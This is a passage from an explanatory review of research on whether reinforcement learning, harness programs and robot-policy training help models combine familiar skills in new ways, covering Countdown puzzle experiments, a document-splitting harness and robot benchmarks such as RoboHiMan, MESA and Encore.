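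Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated the two using Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. The researchers classified each solution by its pattern, in this case A × B × C + D, and trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights on puzzles with three or four numbers.

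To test new combinations without changing the length, they removed the pattern A/B + C from training, along with every four-number pattern built from it. The model still practised division and addition in other patterns. After reinforcement learning, it produced the missing patterns and used them correctly, first with three numbers and then with four.

The researchers also found that the original model sometimes wrote the missing patterns, but very rarely for puzzles that those patterns solved, even with 512 times as many sampled answers as in training. Reinforcement learning therefore taught the model when to use patterns it could already write.

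The model may still have been rewarded for using the missing patterns in training, because a puzzle built from an allowed pattern can have other solutions and the reward accepts any correct expression. For example, 4 × 2 − 3 and 4/2 + 3 both make the target 5 from the numbers 4, 2 and 3. Researchers could prevent this by excluding every training puzzle that a missing pattern also solves.

For longer puzzles, Park and colleagues report pass@32, the share of puzzles that the model solves at least once in 32 attempts. The smallest model scored 94% with four numbers, 68% with five and 41% with six, although it was never trained with more than four. A model can score well on this measure even if most of its attempts fail. If all the five-number puzzles were equally hard, a success rate of 3.5% per attempt would be enough to reach 68%.

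Accuracy depended on a pattern's structure as well as its length. Among four-number patterns whose main operation is division, the smallest model was right 88% of the time when each side of the division had two numbers, 77% when the left side had three, and 61% when the right side had three, as in A/(B − C/D). Park and colleagues suggest that this last kind is hard because the model writes from left to right, so it has to choose the division before it has worked out the complicated part that follows.

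Yuan and colleagues' 64% on new pairs measures performance on new combinations of a familiar length, while their lower scores with three and four functions also reflect the greater length.

### Combining parts with an outside program

Software around a model can do some of the combining. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained language models inside a harness, a program that controls what text each call to the model receives. In the version that generalised best, a long document stays outside the model's prompt, and the model writes code that divides the document into pieces, sends each piece to a new call to the model, and combines the answers.

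For example, a model might count the spam in 1,000 messages by splitting them into 50 batches of 20 and making one call per batch. With 8,000 messages, the same code would make 400 calls. The task is eight times longer, but each call still receives only 20 messages, so every call is still familiar.

The researchers trained a model with 30 billion weights on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With this harness, scores on the long tasks rose along with scores on the short ones. Without a harness, the same model did well in training but improved less on the long tasks. The harness also helped the model transfer what it had learned to new subjects that needed a similar strategy, such as from matching texts by writing style to matching maths problems.

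They then trained a 27-billion-parameter model on artificial exercises that imitated individual calls within the harness. On eight difficult benchmarks, it scored 26.9% higher on average than the original model in the same harness. Practice on parts improved performance on whole tasks, unlike in the results of He and colleagues. The harness may explain the difference, because it already provides a way to pass results from one part to another.

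Here the whole system composes, and the evidence about the network alone is weaker. But the network does more than a module in the CompoSuite agent does, because it writes the code that breaks the task into parts. People supplied the means of making separate calls, and the model learned how to use them.

#### What these results mean for the strongest models

The studies that disagree about reinforcement learning used models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, and the harness experiments trained models with at most 30 billion. These results don't establish a limit on what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do. *OMEGA* also tested four leading models of early 2025, whose accuracy fell towards zero on its most complex problems, but much stronger models have since replaced them. Zhang and colleagues included GPT-6 Astra, a far more recent model, but only as a reference point for scores in their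 harness.

A stronger model may learn to compose from fewer examples, or may already have learned to do so in pretraining. Its larger training set also makes it harder to know which combinations are new to it. Researchers could give such a model invented functions, with their definitions in the prompt, and compare its success on single functions, pairs and longer chains. This would test how well the model composes, but not whether it learned to compose from reinforcement learning.

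### Robot policies

General-purpose robot policies raise similar questions. Many start from a model pretrained on images and text, and a written instruction serves as the task descriptor. But most learn by imitating demonstrations, so their results are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

In *RoboHiMan* (2025), a test of long robot tasks, policies failed almost completely on unseen composite tasks. As in Countdown, such failures can come from the tasks' length as well as their novelty. Comparing these results with results on practised tasks of the same length can show how much of the failure comes from the new combination.

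*MESA* (November 2026) tests policies on slightly changed versions of familiar tasks. The change is enough to make a policy fail if it recognises the scene and repeats its old routine, so the test is good at detecting memorisation. Passing is weaker evidence of composition, because the policy may have only slightly adjusted something it had practised.

Some recent methods do better. Li and colleagues' geometric method roughly doubled success on withheld pairings of robot and task, and Wang and colleagues' policy succeeded in over 50% of attempts after one demonstration of each combination. *Encore*, whose program-writing agent resembles a harness, scored highest. The agent's final programs succeeded in over 90% of attempts, but only after it had tested and revised them.
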